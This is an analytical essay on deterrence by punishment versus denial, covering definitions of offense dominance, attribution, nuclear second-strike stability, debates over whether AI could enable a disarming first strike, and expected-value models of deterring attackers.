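# Deterrence by punishment when attacks cannot be blocked: what attribution can and cannot do

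## Denial, punishment and two meanings of offense dominance

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by persuading the would-be attacker that it will not be worthwhile. A defender can do this by denial, which means making the attack likely to fail, or by punishment, which means threatening to penalize the attacker afterwards, whether or not the attack succeeds. Punishment also requires attribution, which means establishing who carried out or ordered an attack with enough confidence to act on it. Most of the theory was developed for armies and nuclear weapons, but the same distinction applies to burglars, hackers and anyone who might release a pathogen. A related idea, the offense-defense balance, concerns whether attacking or defending is easier. People call a situation offense-dominant when attacking is much easier, and they usually mean it as a warning.

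Imagine a town of timber houses where anyone with a match can burn down any house, and no lock, sprinkler or fire brigade can save it. The town's detectives identify every arsonist within a week and never accuse the wrong person. The courthouse and jail are stone, so arsonists cannot escape punishment by burning them down. Sentences are long, so hardly anyone sets fires.

Whether attack has the advantage in this town depends on whether we mean how easily an attack would succeed or how often attacks happen. A fire inspector would say that it does, because the houses are made of timber. An insurer would see almost no claims and charge a low premium. Both are right, but it would be a mistake to forecast the number of fires from the inspector's finding, or to conclude from the insurer's records that the houses are fireproof.

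### Snyder's distinction

The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished denial from punishment in a 1959 Princeton research monograph and developed the distinction in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), which tries to fit the two ideas in its title into one framework. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, quotes the contrast Snyder worked from, in which deterrence acts on an enemy's intentions and defense reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. A strong wall does both, since it discourages raiders who see it and stops those who come anyway. A threat to bomb the raiders' capital only deters, because carrying it out after a raid restores nothing the raid destroyed. In Snyder's terms, a town that relies only on such a threat can have strong deterrence with no defense.

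For most of history few people needed the distinction, because the same army both deterred attacks and fought them off. According to the Kirkus review of Snyder's book, the long-range bomber and then nuclear weapons separated these functions. A bomber fleet can ruin the country that sent an invading army and still do little to stop the army.

The two kinds of deterrence tend to fail in different ways. Yamashita, working from Snyder's monograph, compares them by how likely the defender is to carry out the response and how much it would hurt. Denial scores high on likelihood and low on damage, and the attacker can estimate the damage fairly easily, because a good deal of official information about the defending forces is available. Punishment would hurt far more, but the attacker has reason to doubt that it will come, and its size is hard to calculate. The doubt arises because a government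 that has threatened enormous destruction may hesitate when the other side can answer in kind. (The arsonist in the timber town has no such hope. He cannot threaten the stone courthouse, and the whole arrangement leans on that detail more than it first appears to.)

The line between denial and punishment is not perfectly sharp, as Snyder recognized. Troops who lose a battle at the border still kill some of the attackers, so they punish the attacker even if the invasion succeeds. Forces of denial can also strengthen a threat of punishment, and Snyder gave the example of the American soldiers stationed in Cold War Europe as a tripwire. A small garrison could not have stopped a Soviet army, but its destruction would have made American retaliation more likely, and Soviet planners could see that. The distinction therefore sorts effects better than it sorts weapons or units, because one garrison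 can have both effects in different amounts.

### Definitions that look at the attack

The best-known definitions of the offense-defense balance are based on denial, because they concern whether an attack works and what it costs. Robert Jervis gave the classic version in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978): offense has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. Jervis wanted to explain why states that only want to be safe still arm against each other. He argued that they fear each other less when defense has the advantage, and also when they can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one.

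Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, used the term more loosely. He observes that conquest is almost never easier than defense, so he calls a situation offense-dominant when conquest is merely easier than usual. He suggests measuring this by the chance that a determined aggressor could subjugate a state with comparable resources, or by the resource advantage the aggressor would need for a given chance of success. He wanted to explain wars, and argues that when conquest is easy, states seize what they can, strike first for fear that the other side will, hide their plans and race to arm, all of which make war more likely. He also holds that believing conquest is easy produces the same behavior, and that states believe this more often than it is true.

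Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, also in 1998, defined the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces a defender needs to hold it. A ratio above one favors defense. An essay in the newsletter The Course Correct illustrates this with invented countries. Countryland wants half of mountainous Nationplace, and attacking would cost it three times what Nationplace must spend to resist, so the balance is 3:1. If Countryland wants all of Nationplace, whose small population would have to spread out to defend it, the balance falls to 1:1. Against a third country with an exposed coast, the balance is 1:2, which favors offense.

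These figures apply to a particular attacker with a particular aim, and they change when the roles reverse. Suppose that Nationplace, which has spent its whole budget on offensive forces, could seize half of Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland would have to pay to prevent it. Multiplying the two balances, 3:1 and 1:6, gives 1:2, so the pair as a whole leans toward attack even though one of the two countries is very hard to invade. A claim that a weapon is offense-dominant therefore omits most of the inputs unless it specifies who is using the weapon, against whom, and for what purpose.

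The people who use this vocabulary most freely today are often deciding which technologies to build. The Course Correct points to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Buterin's program of "defensive acceleration" would speed up protective technologies, and Amodei has written about an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology that later inventions might shift. A denial-based definition makes sense for such decisions, because someone choosing whether to fund vaccines or better software patching wants to know how much harder each would make an attack.

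These accounts include punishment, but only indirectly. Van Evera writes that aggressors fear reprisal less when conquest is easy, because they win decisively and leave the victim less able to hit back. Ease of attack and freedom from punishment therefore tend to occur together in wars of conquest, which is probably why the classic theorists felt little pressure to separate them. Burning a house in the timber town is different because it doesn't weaken the detectives.

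The cost ratio also leaves unclear which costs belong on the attacker's side. In the essay on The Course Correct, another invented country, Stateground, has contagious biological weapons but has never used them on Countryland because the disease would spread back to its own people. Then Countryland builds a wall against invasion. The wall also keeps the disease in, which greatly lowers the cost of an attack. The cost that had restrained Stateground would have come after a successful attack. If the ratio can include this kind of blowback, it is fair to ask why it should leave out a prison sentence. The best answer seems to be that blowback follows from the weapon itself and falls on the attacker even if nobody ever identifies him, while punishment requires somebody to work out who did it and decide to act. A definition meant to describe weapons and terrain can reasonably include blowback and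 exclude punishment.

### Definitions that look at what happens to the attacker

On the attribution-based definition, offense is dominant when attackers can expect to gain because nobody will identify and punish them, whether or not anyone could have stopped the attack. This usage has no founding text comparable to Jervis's. It mostly appears in arguments about why cooperation holds, such as why shops survive in cities where anyone could break their windows with a brick, or how rivals with no common ruler could keep an agreement that each is able to break. People who make such arguments want to know whether a peaceful arrangement will last, and for that, whether attackers can expect to gain matters more than whether attacks can be blocked.

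Cryptography has something close to a formal version of this idea. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell considered parties who compute something together without trusting one another, some of whom would cheat if they could get away with it but would rather behave than be caught. A protocol can count as secure against such parties even if cheating remains possible, as long as the honest participants will notice an attempt with at least some fixed probability. Aumann and Lindell accepted this weaker guarantee because protocols that rule out every kind of cheating are much less efficient. The same reasoning applies to the timber town, where rebuilding every house in brick might cost more than employing good detectives.

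The strategic-studies scholar Stephan Frühling counts deterrence by punishment as a form of defense. On his account the timber town is well defended, and the question of offense dominance hardly arises. This usage suits a government planner, who pays for interceptors and retaliatory missiles out of one budget and wants to know what each adds to the country's safety. But it leaves no separate word for what still protects people when a threat fails to deter an attacker, which Snyder calls defense.

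### Where the definitions part

The definitions are easiest to compare if we ask separately whether defenders can block an attack and whether they can find and punish the attacker.

| | Defenders can find and punish the attacker | Defenders cannot find or punish the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can block the attack** | An armored invasion through defended mountains. Neither definition gives offense dominance. | Anonymous password-guessing against accounts that also require a code from the owner's phone. Neither definition gives offense dominance. |
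| **Defenders cannot block the attack** | Arson in the timber town; a nuclear strike by a state that everyone can identify. Offense-dominant on the denial-based definition only. | The Titan Rain intrusions into American computer networks. Offense-dominant on both definitions. |

Titan Rain was a series of computer break-ins in the early 2000s. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, experts suspected the Chinese government but could not rule out rogue Chinese civilians, or another country that had arranged its digital traces to frame China. The intruders got in and the United States had nobody it could confidently punish, which is a bad position under either definition of offense dominance.

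The definitions agree on the password-guessing case even though the guessers go unpunished, because an attacker whose attempts all fail has nothing to gain from impunity. But this holds only if "block" means defeating a whole campaign. After the Irish Republican Army tried to kill Margaret Thatcher in a Brighton hotel in 1984, it said that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. If a lock has a 99 percent chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, someone who can try 100 times without penalty has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Punishing failed attempts is one way to stop the retries, so attribution can be useful even where the defenses are good. An imperfect defense against anonymous attackers belongs in the bottom row of the table, whatever its success rate on a single day.

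The two meanings of offense dominance lead to different recommendations only for attacks that defenders cannot block but can punish. Someone who hears that the timber town is offense-dominant will want to rebuild in brick or, if that is impossible, to ration matches or watch everyone who buys them. Both of these measures burden people who only want to light a stove. Someone who thinks that attackers have nothing to gain will want to protect the detectives' budget, the town's records and the stone courthouse, and will leave match sales unrestricted.

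In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Buterin contrasts defenses that "armor the sheep" with defenses that "hunt down all the wolves", and he favors the armor. He argues that universal surveillance by a dominant power is unworkable in a world without one, and that a powerful AI could easily subvert top-down defenses and use them to attack. Punishment after the fact fits neither description well, because it acts only after an attack and only against the attacker.

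The timber town's reliance on the threat of prison has a weakness that a count of fires will not reveal. In an ordinary year, the timber town and the brick town may have the same number of arson attempts, perhaps none. But when the threat fails to deter someone, the brick town is left with a scorched wall, while the timber town loses a house. How much worse the timber town does in a bad year depends on how much one match can destroy. A town can live with losing a house now and then, but if a single match could burn down the whole town, one arsonist who did not mind prison would be enough to destroy it.

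### Technology and behavior

There is a good case against using one phrase for both conditions. In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones (2001) reviews two decades of argument over the definition and reports that several critics faulted Van Evera for including so many factors in the balance, among them alliances and domestic politics, that his main prediction, that war is likelier when conquest is easy, becomes true by definition. This complaint applies even more strongly to the attribution-based definition. If offense is dominant when attackers can expect to gain, the claim that offense dominance leads to attacks is barely a prediction. A definition limited to technology avoids this problem because it leaves open whether people behave as the technology would suggest.

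Offense dominance can mean that conquest is easy or that states attempt it often, and the two often don't coincide. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* points out that the number of combat deaths is not a measure of the balance, though the two may move together. Theorists expect more conflict when offense has the advantage, but they also expect longer wars when defense has it, and longer wars can kill more people, as the First World War did. James Fearon has argued that easy conquest ought to make states more careful, because war then carries a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that very few policymakers in history have reasoned that way. Fearon's hypothesis can be stated only if offense dominance is defined by how easy conquest is, rather than by how often states attempt it.

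Lynn-Jones had defended the narrow technological definition in an earlier article, but by 2001 he thought scholars should stop looking for a single offense-defense balance and accept that they had several theories, with different causes and effects.

One defense of the attribution-based definition is that governments regulate conduct. An official deciding whether to restrict a technology or monitor its users needs to know whether attacks will happen, which depends on more than the technology. This point has some force in current debates about advanced AI. A common argument holds that AI will help people design cheap weapons that nobody can defend against, so some central authority must keep the means of making them from spreading. That conclusion also depends on whether the threat of punishment would deter attacks. Those who make the argument usually reply that threats of retaliation stop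 working once too many people hold the weapon. They may well be right, but this is a claim about how many attackers there are and what they fear, and studying the weapon cannot confirm it.

The Course Correct goes further and concludes that peace comes from statecraft rather than innovation. Its countries are invented, so the essay shows how a defensive technology could backfire but not how often one does. "Rather than" also seems too strong, because the essay's own example depends on what a wall does to a disease. A more modest version is sound: whether an attack is worthwhile depends partly on institutions, which can change while the technology stays the same. If the timber town cuts its detectives' pay and the best of them leave, its houses are as flammable as before, but the town moves from the punishable column of the table to the unpunishable one. Would-be arsonists may take some time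 to notice. A false rumor that the detectives have left could also lead to arson while they are still working.

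## Nuclear weapons as the model case

From the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's cities, and neither could prevent it. Each expected retaliation if it attacked. Neither attacked the other, and many strategists judged the arrangement stable. People who argue that a threat of punishment can substitute for defenses usually have this case in mind, so it matters what the arrangement depended on.

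### Why nobody could block the missiles

A long-range missile takes less than thirty minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time a defender has to notice the launch, predict the paths of perhaps hundreds of objects crossing space at twenty times the speed of sound, and hit them with interceptors. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discuss these difficulties in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), an interview by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Lalwani thinks American interceptors would probably stop a single missile. A barrage is much harder to stop because the defender doesn't know which direction it will come from and the attacker can mix the warheads with decoys, which often cost far less than interceptors.

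A defense that destroyed 99 percent of warheads would still let ten through from a salvo of a thousand, and ten warheads can ruin ten cities. The world's stockpile of warheads peaked at 70,300 during the Cold War, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025).

Cost also heavily favored the attacker. Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, explains this with the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to neutralize each weapon the other side adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins any spending race. Winter-Levy mentions a proposed American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and could perhaps block North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

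### Jervis's argument

In the 1978 article that gave the classic definition of offensive advantage, Robert Jervis wrote that defense against nuclear weapons was impossible, and he called this "a triumph not of the offense, but of deterrence". The victim could not stop an attack but could destroy the attacker in return, so attacking made no sense. For his purposes, Jervis considered this result "the equivalent of the primacy of the defense".

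The equivalence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Jervis argued that security becomes cheap when both sides have it. The United States was spending less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack, and most of that bought spare systems as insurance. Both sides can be secure at once, because protecting a retaliatory force costs much less than threatening one, so neither has to answer every increase in the other's arsenal. Neither side gains by striking first in a crisis.

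Deterrence by punishment reverses the usual sense of offensive and defensive weapons. A missile aimed at a city counts as defensive because its owner can credibly threaten to use it only in response to an attack, while missile defenses around a state's own cities count as offensive because a state that no longer feared retaliation could do as it liked to its rival. Some arms controllers therefore opposed missile defenses around cities but favored them around missile silos.

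Jervis's "equivalent" applies only to how states behave while the threat holds. If the threat fails, a state that relied on it has no protection from the attack, whereas a state with effective defenses does. A threat of mutual ruin also deters a narrower range of actions than a defense can block. Jervis thought a state could credibly threaten such retaliation only for an attack on itself or its closest allies, and that lesser disputes would depend on which side seemed more willing to run risks. Winter-Levy calls this a "balance of nerves". He points out that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet Washington still has limited leverage over Moscow on matters the Russians care about enough.

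### What the stability rested on

Few actors have had nuclear weapons. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, counts nine nuclear states in his 2019 article *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* and notes that no group outside government is believed ever to have had a bomb. He attributes this partly to treaties and partly to the luck that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. A threat has to work on everyone who holds the weapon, and there were few enough holders that governments could study and talk to each one.

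Each missile also had a visible origin. Satellites can see the hot flare of a launch, radars can follow the flight, and a missile that rises from a silo in Siberia leaves little doubt about its owner. Submarines blur this somewhat, because a launch point in the open ocean carries no flag. There the small number of suspects did part of the detective work. (A bomb that somebody smuggled in by truck would show no launch point at all, and finding its owner would be a job for forensic chemists.)

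The leaders on both sides had a great deal to lose, since they governed cities and territory and most of them wanted to stay alive and in power. Bostrom observes that only someone with quite unusual values would destroy a city at great cost and risk to himself. The Cold War does not show whether the threat of punishment deters such people, because none of them had nuclear weapons.

The remaining condition, that enough forces survive a first strike, took deliberate work to meet. Before the mid-1960s, according to Bostrom, American war plans leaned much more toward striking Soviet nuclear forces preemptively in a crisis. The United States briefly kept bombers in the air around the clock so that an attack could not catch them all on the ground, but this was expensive and made accidents more likely. Another option was to put missiles in hardened silos, but enough silos to guarantee retaliation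 might also hold enough missiles to destroy the other side's silos.

How dangerous silos are depends on how many missiles an attacker must use to destroy each one. Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. An attacker who fires all 1,000 missiles destroys only 500 and has none left, while the other side still has 500. If each missile carries ten warheads instead, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve. Either side could do this by striking first, which is why Jervis and many arms controllers disliked missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads.

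### How submarines secured retaliation

Submarines avoided most of this. Seawater is almost opaque to radar, so hunters depend mainly on sound, and modern submarines are hard to hear over the noise of the ocean. Winter-Levy describes a search across tens of millions of square miles for boats so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. One American submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a first strike that missed a single boat could be a disaster for the attacker.

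Jervis saw a further advantage in submarines. Their missiles are no use for finding other submarines, whereas a silo-based missile can destroy another silo-based missile. One side could therefore double its submarine fleet without endangering the other's. He thought this cut the central link in the arms race, because the other side had no military reason to respond.

The Soviet Union had less of this security than the United States. Its submarines were noisier, and to reach the open Atlantic they had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy could listen for them. Winter-Levy reports that from the 1960s to the 1980s the Americans became better at tracking them than most accounts acknowledge, though never good enough to be sure of destroying them all. Deterrence still held, perhaps because rough uncertainty about success is enough to restrain an attacker,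 or perhaps because American leaders did not want to attack anyway. It is hard to tell from the historical record which explanation is right.

### Bostrom's "safe first strike"

Bostrom asks what would have happened if technology had made retaliation impossible. In his "safe first strike" counterfactual, submarines are easy to track, and a nuclear explosion disables other nuclear weapons over a much wider radius than in reality. Launches are also very hard to detect, so neither side can fire its missiles while the enemy's are still in flight. Whoever strikes first destroys the other side and suffers relatively little damage, or at least believes it will.

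A state in that world may attack even if it wants nothing from its rival. Let L be what it would lose if it were struck first, F what it would lose if it struck first (including any guilt and fallout it cares about), and p the probability that the rival is about to strike. If waiting has no other downside, attacking looks better whenever p × L is greater than F. With secure second-strike forces, F is about as large as L, so the state would have to be nearly certain of an imminent attack, and even then it would gain almost nothing by striking first. If F is only a tenth of L, attacking looks better once p is a little over ten percent. Each government knows that the other is making the same calculation, which raises p for both.

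Attribution does not help if a first strike destroys the victim's means of retaliation. Hidden launches would deprive the victim of warning, but with only two superpowers, the survivors would still know who had attacked them. In the timber town, the equivalent is a courthouse and jail also made of wood. A sensible arsonist would burn those first, and the detectives could then identify him but the town could not punish him. The attribution-based definition of offense dominance therefore has to include whether the means of punishment would survive an attack. In nuclear strategy, nearly all the money and effort went into ensuring that they would.

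The early nuclear years suggest how strong the temptation to strike first would be. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, recalls that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither happened. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even during the few years when it alone had the bomb. Winter-Levy explains this by American leaders' reluctance to start another war or look like the aggressor, and their doubt that the public would accept it. This restraint belongs in F, and it may be large. But American leaders showed it when the other side had no bomb to fear, so it is weak evidence of how two frightened powers would behave if each could disarm the other.

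### How much of it was luck

Bostrom notes that some scholars credit the world's survival of the Cold War to a good deal of luck. In the best-known incident, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command center outside Moscow just after midnight on September 26, 1983. According to Nazir and Imtiaz's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, the early-warning system reported five American missiles at its highest confidence level, and protocol required him to report the attack to his superiors at once. Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm. Four years earlier, American warning screens had shown a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.

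One reply is that these incidents show the safeguards working, since people checked the alarms and the alarms were false. Petrov later explained that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, which is sound reasoning only if five missiles can't disarm the victim. The survivability of Soviet forces therefore helped him dismiss the warning, and would have given his superiors a reason to wait even if he had passed it on. I think this is the best part of the reply, though it doesn't remove the worry that a more obedient officer might have been on duty.

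Forty years without a nuclear war is only limited evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of war had been one percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for forty years would have been about 67 percent. At two percent a year it would have been about 45 percent, and at ten percent, between one and two percent. The record makes a very high annual risk hard to believe, but it is consistent with a risk high enough that nuclear war would probably destroy civilization within a century or two.

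### Could AI make a first strike safe?

Fears that technology would undo the second strike are older than current AI. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that two leading scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how AI could do this, through a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, systems that pinpoint every mobile launcher, and missile defenses good enough to stop any remaining missiles. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that if artificial general intelligence leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the race to build it will not rule the world, but if it breaks deterrence, other states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate, which endangers the winner too.

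Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that deterrence will probably survive. They accept that AI could help find nuclear weapons, most obviously mobile launchers, since the United States probably already collects more imagery and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. To find submarines, software might combine sonar with magnetic sensors and satellite radar that detects wakes. But the countries hiding these weapons can respond, often cheaply. They can play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers, hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, or drive the real ones faster.

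Attacking the command network looks more promising. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most likely way for AI to matter, but expects it to delay retaliation at most. Pimpale agrees that AI is unlikely to hack warning systems outright, though he thinks vulnerabilities it discovers could confuse or slow them. Even a completely successful attack on the command network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a launch if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

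All of these attacks would have to succeed together on the first attempt, without a rehearsal, and I find this the hardest part of the case to answer. Nobody can test a disarming strike on real submarines, and a trial intrusion into a rival's nuclear network might look like the start of a war. Lalwani imagines telling an American president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's weapons are. The president would have to believe this and risk American cities on it. If five percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal survived, the United States could still suffer terribly.

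How much that five percent matters is disputed. American policy has long aimed at damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that thinks this way might act while far from certain, in which case better targeting software would matter well before it was perfect.

Pimpale argues, against the optimists, that each obstacle to a first strike has held because overcoming it was too expensive, and that AI could make it cheap. He thinks that by the mid-2030s, automated engineering could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold for the country that leads in AI. That country could afford radar and laser satellites to expose submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads, and he estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands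 of people rather than millions, which would weaken one restraint on leaders.

Pimpale's figures don't quite support the reversal. In his example, the price of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold cut, but he forecasts only a tenfold one. That would make the interceptor cost as much as the $1 million missile, and decoys would then give the attacker the advantage again. He bases the forecast on the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold cut would have to come from manufacturing and components. He gives reasons to expect savings there, such as instruments that cost $100,000 although their parts cost a few thousand, but much of that saving comes from mass production, whether or not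 AI does the design work.

On the other hand, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that takes a middle position, points out that interceptors only need to catch what a first strike has missed. The essay still doubts that finding and destroying the weapons would be enough to justify an attack, and expects nuclear arsenals mainly to buy time. China could use that time to improve its forces because it has its own AI industry. Russia has a huge arsenal but almost no capacity to compete in AI, and the smaller nuclear powers have neither advantage. That ranking seems right to me, and it means that the answer to whether AI will end nuclear deterrence may be different for Pakistan than for China.

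Much depends on whether rivals can adapt faster than the leader can turn AI into a military advantage. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, could change their conclusion. The satellites and interceptors Pimpale describes would take years to build, and rivals could see the construction. But rivals might not notice a breakthrough in software that analyzes intelligence a state already collects, and a rival that doesn't know its submarines can be found has no reason to change how it hides them.

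The opposite mistake, believing that a safe force has become vulnerable, is also dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that as preventive strikes become more feasible, nuclear states will move toward hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous warnings more seriously. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes Lowther and McGiffin, who suggested in 2019 that shorter warning times might require an automated American response system based on AI. Such a system would remove the person who, like Petrov, could judge a warning to be false. Horowitz (2026) expects states that trust their second-strike forces to be less likely to adopt AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed.

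States now find it harder to agree on restraint. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026, and Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, Russia and China are all seeking to upgrade their forces while bringing AI into their command systems. Jervis suggested in 1978 that a state could show its peaceful intentions by giving up research on hunting submarines. But he also noted that without that research, a state can't tell whether its own submarines are still hidden, a problem AI has not removed.

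## How likely and how severe punishment must be

Nuclear deterrence was an extreme case because the victim of a missile attack would almost certainly have known who launched it, and the attacker would have lost nearly everything in retaliation. Burglars and hackers face smaller penalties and have a fair chance of escaping punishment. The threat of punishment can still deter them, and a simple inequality gives how likely and how severe the punishment must be.

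### The condition for deterrence

Suppose an attacker cares only about his own gains and losses, and gains and loses nothing if he doesn't attack. His decision then depends on six quantities. B, C and S must be on the same scale, such as the amount of money that would matter equally to him.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the timber town |
|---|---|---|
| B | The attacker's gain if the attack succeeds | What it is worth to the arsonist to see the house burn |
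| C | The cost of making the attack | A match and an evening |
| d | The chance that defenders block it | Zero, because timber burns |
| a | The chance that they correctly identify the attacker | Close to one, thanks to the detectives |
| r | The chance that punishment then follows | The chance that the court convicts |
| S | How much the punishment hurts the attacker | Years in jail |

The attacker pays C whatever happens. His attack succeeds with probability 1 − d, so the gain is worth (1 − d)B to him on average. Punishment reaches him only if the defenders identify him and then act, which has probability a × r, so on average it costs him a·r·S. He does better to stay at home when

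(1 − d)B − C < a·r·S

Walls, locks and vaccines lower the left side by raising d, or by raising C when they force the attacker to buy better tools. If the left side falls below zero, he has no reason to try, even if nobody would punish him. Detectives, courts and retaliatory missiles affect the right side.

Suppose an attack cannot be blocked and costs nothing to make, so that d and C are both zero, and let B be 10 and S be 100. If the defenders identify and punish one attacker in twenty, a·r is 0.05 and the expected punishment is 5, which is less than the benefit, so the attack is worthwhile. If they punish one in five, the expected punishment is 20, and the attack is not worthwhile. The expected punishment equals the benefit when they punish one in ten. Deterrence by punishment can therefore work even if most attackers go unpunished, provided the penalty is much larger than the benefit.

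Because a and r multiply, a high value of one can't make up for a very low value of the other. If detectives identify nine arsonists in ten but prosecutors take only one in ten of those cases to court, a·r is 0.09 and an arsonist still expects to gain. Denial and punishment reinforce each other. If a lock stops 99 percent of attempts, the left side falls from 10 to 0.1, and the defenders need to punish only slightly more than one attempt in a thousand. That small risk is enough to deter a patient attacker, who could otherwise keep trying until the lock failed.

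The inequality simplifies in several ways. It treats a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 as exactly as bad as a certain loss of 10, but not everyone feels that way about risk. It assumes that the attacker keeps his gain even after the defenders catch him. It also assumes that people who don't attack are safe. If defenders sometimes punish the wrong person, not attacking carries a risk too, and the threat deters less.

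### Attackers with little to lose

S has an upper limit, because no court or army can take more from an attacker than he has. Suppose that everything the arsonist could lose, including his freedom, is worth 8 to him, while B is still 10. Even if the detectives and the court never fail, he comes out 2 ahead. Better attribution cannot help, because a·r is already at its maximum of one. Some denial would help. If the town could put out half of all fires in time, his expected gain would fall to 5, and the threat of losing 8 would deter him again as long as a·r was above 0.625.

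The economist Steven Shavell studied the same ceiling in accident law. Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if he can't pay what a court orders him to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell points out that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000. He also imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. If the chance of a $10 billion accident were one percent, the expected harm would be $100 million, but the utility's expected penalty would be only $1 million.

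Shavell's injurers are careless rather than hostile, and the ceiling on punishment affects the two differently. Someone who might cause an accident takes too many risks when the possible harm exceeds his assets. A deliberate attacker ignores the harm to his victims and compares his own gain with what he can lose. A person who could do a billion dollars of damage for a private gain of $1,000 is easy to deter if he owns a house and has a reasonable chance of being caught. So a more destructive weapon doesn't necessarily make its users harder to deter, but it does make each failure of deterrence much worse.

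In Shavell's model, injurers who must pay for any harm they cause take no care if their assets are low enough, and they take more care as their assets rise. The incentive is stronger under a negligence rule, where taking proper care removes liability altogether instead of just making it less likely. Some people whose assets are too low to motivate proper care under the first rule therefore take it under negligence. The lesson that a threat deters most when good behavior guarantees safety from it applies fairly well to attackers.

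Insurance could raise the ceiling by adding the insurer's money to the injurer's own. But a person with $30,000 has little reason to buy $100,000 of coverage, because seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses he would never have had to bear. Even when people insure themselves, Shavell finds that they take proper care only if insurers can observe their precautions and price the policy accordingly. Much of the incentive to take care then comes from monitoring before any harm occurs.

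Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish the judgment-proof injurer from the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody catches. Earlier writers had used the two terms as synonyms. In the inequality, the disappearing defendant is a problem of low a and the judgment-proof one a problem of low S. A harsher penalty can in principle compensate for defendants who often disappear, but it adds no deterrence for a person who would already lose everything.

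The ceiling also explains why threatening ruin for every offense is a mistake. A kidnapper who already faces the maximum sentence faces no added punishment for killing the victim. A defender who wants attackers to keep their attacks small has to reserve some punishment for larger ones.

### Becker's trade between certainty and severity

Below the ceiling, only the product a·r·S matters, so halving the chance of punishment and doubling its severity leaves the attacker's calculation unchanged. The economist Gary Becker reached this conclusion in a 1968 essay, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). He assumes that a person commits an offense if he expects to gain more from it than from other uses of his time. He writes p for the probability of conviction, which corresponds to a·r, and f for the punishment expressed in money, which corresponds to S.

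Catching people requires police, judges and juries, while raising a fine costs society almost nothing. If offenders respond only to p × f, Becker shows, society does best to push p arbitrarily close to zero and raise f to match. In the example, the defenders could punish one attacker in a thousand with a penalty of 20,000 instead of one in five with a penalty of 100. The timber town could dismiss nearly all its detectives and ruin one arsonist every few years. Becker observes that English-speaking countries did something like this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when capture was unlikely and sentences were harsh. He suggests that steady political pressure to keep police budgets down could produce such a system.

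He did not think the conclusion held in general. Prison, unlike a fine, costs the public money. People may also dislike a system that destroys one offender while others who did the same thing go free. Most importantly, judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very high, which makes r fall as S rises. If S goes from 100 to 500 and r drops from 0.5 to less than 0.1, the harsher law deters less than the milder one. English law of the period prescribed death for many lesser crimes, but courts seldom carried it out. Governments have the same problem when they threaten each other, since few people would believe a threat to answer every computer intrusion with a missile.

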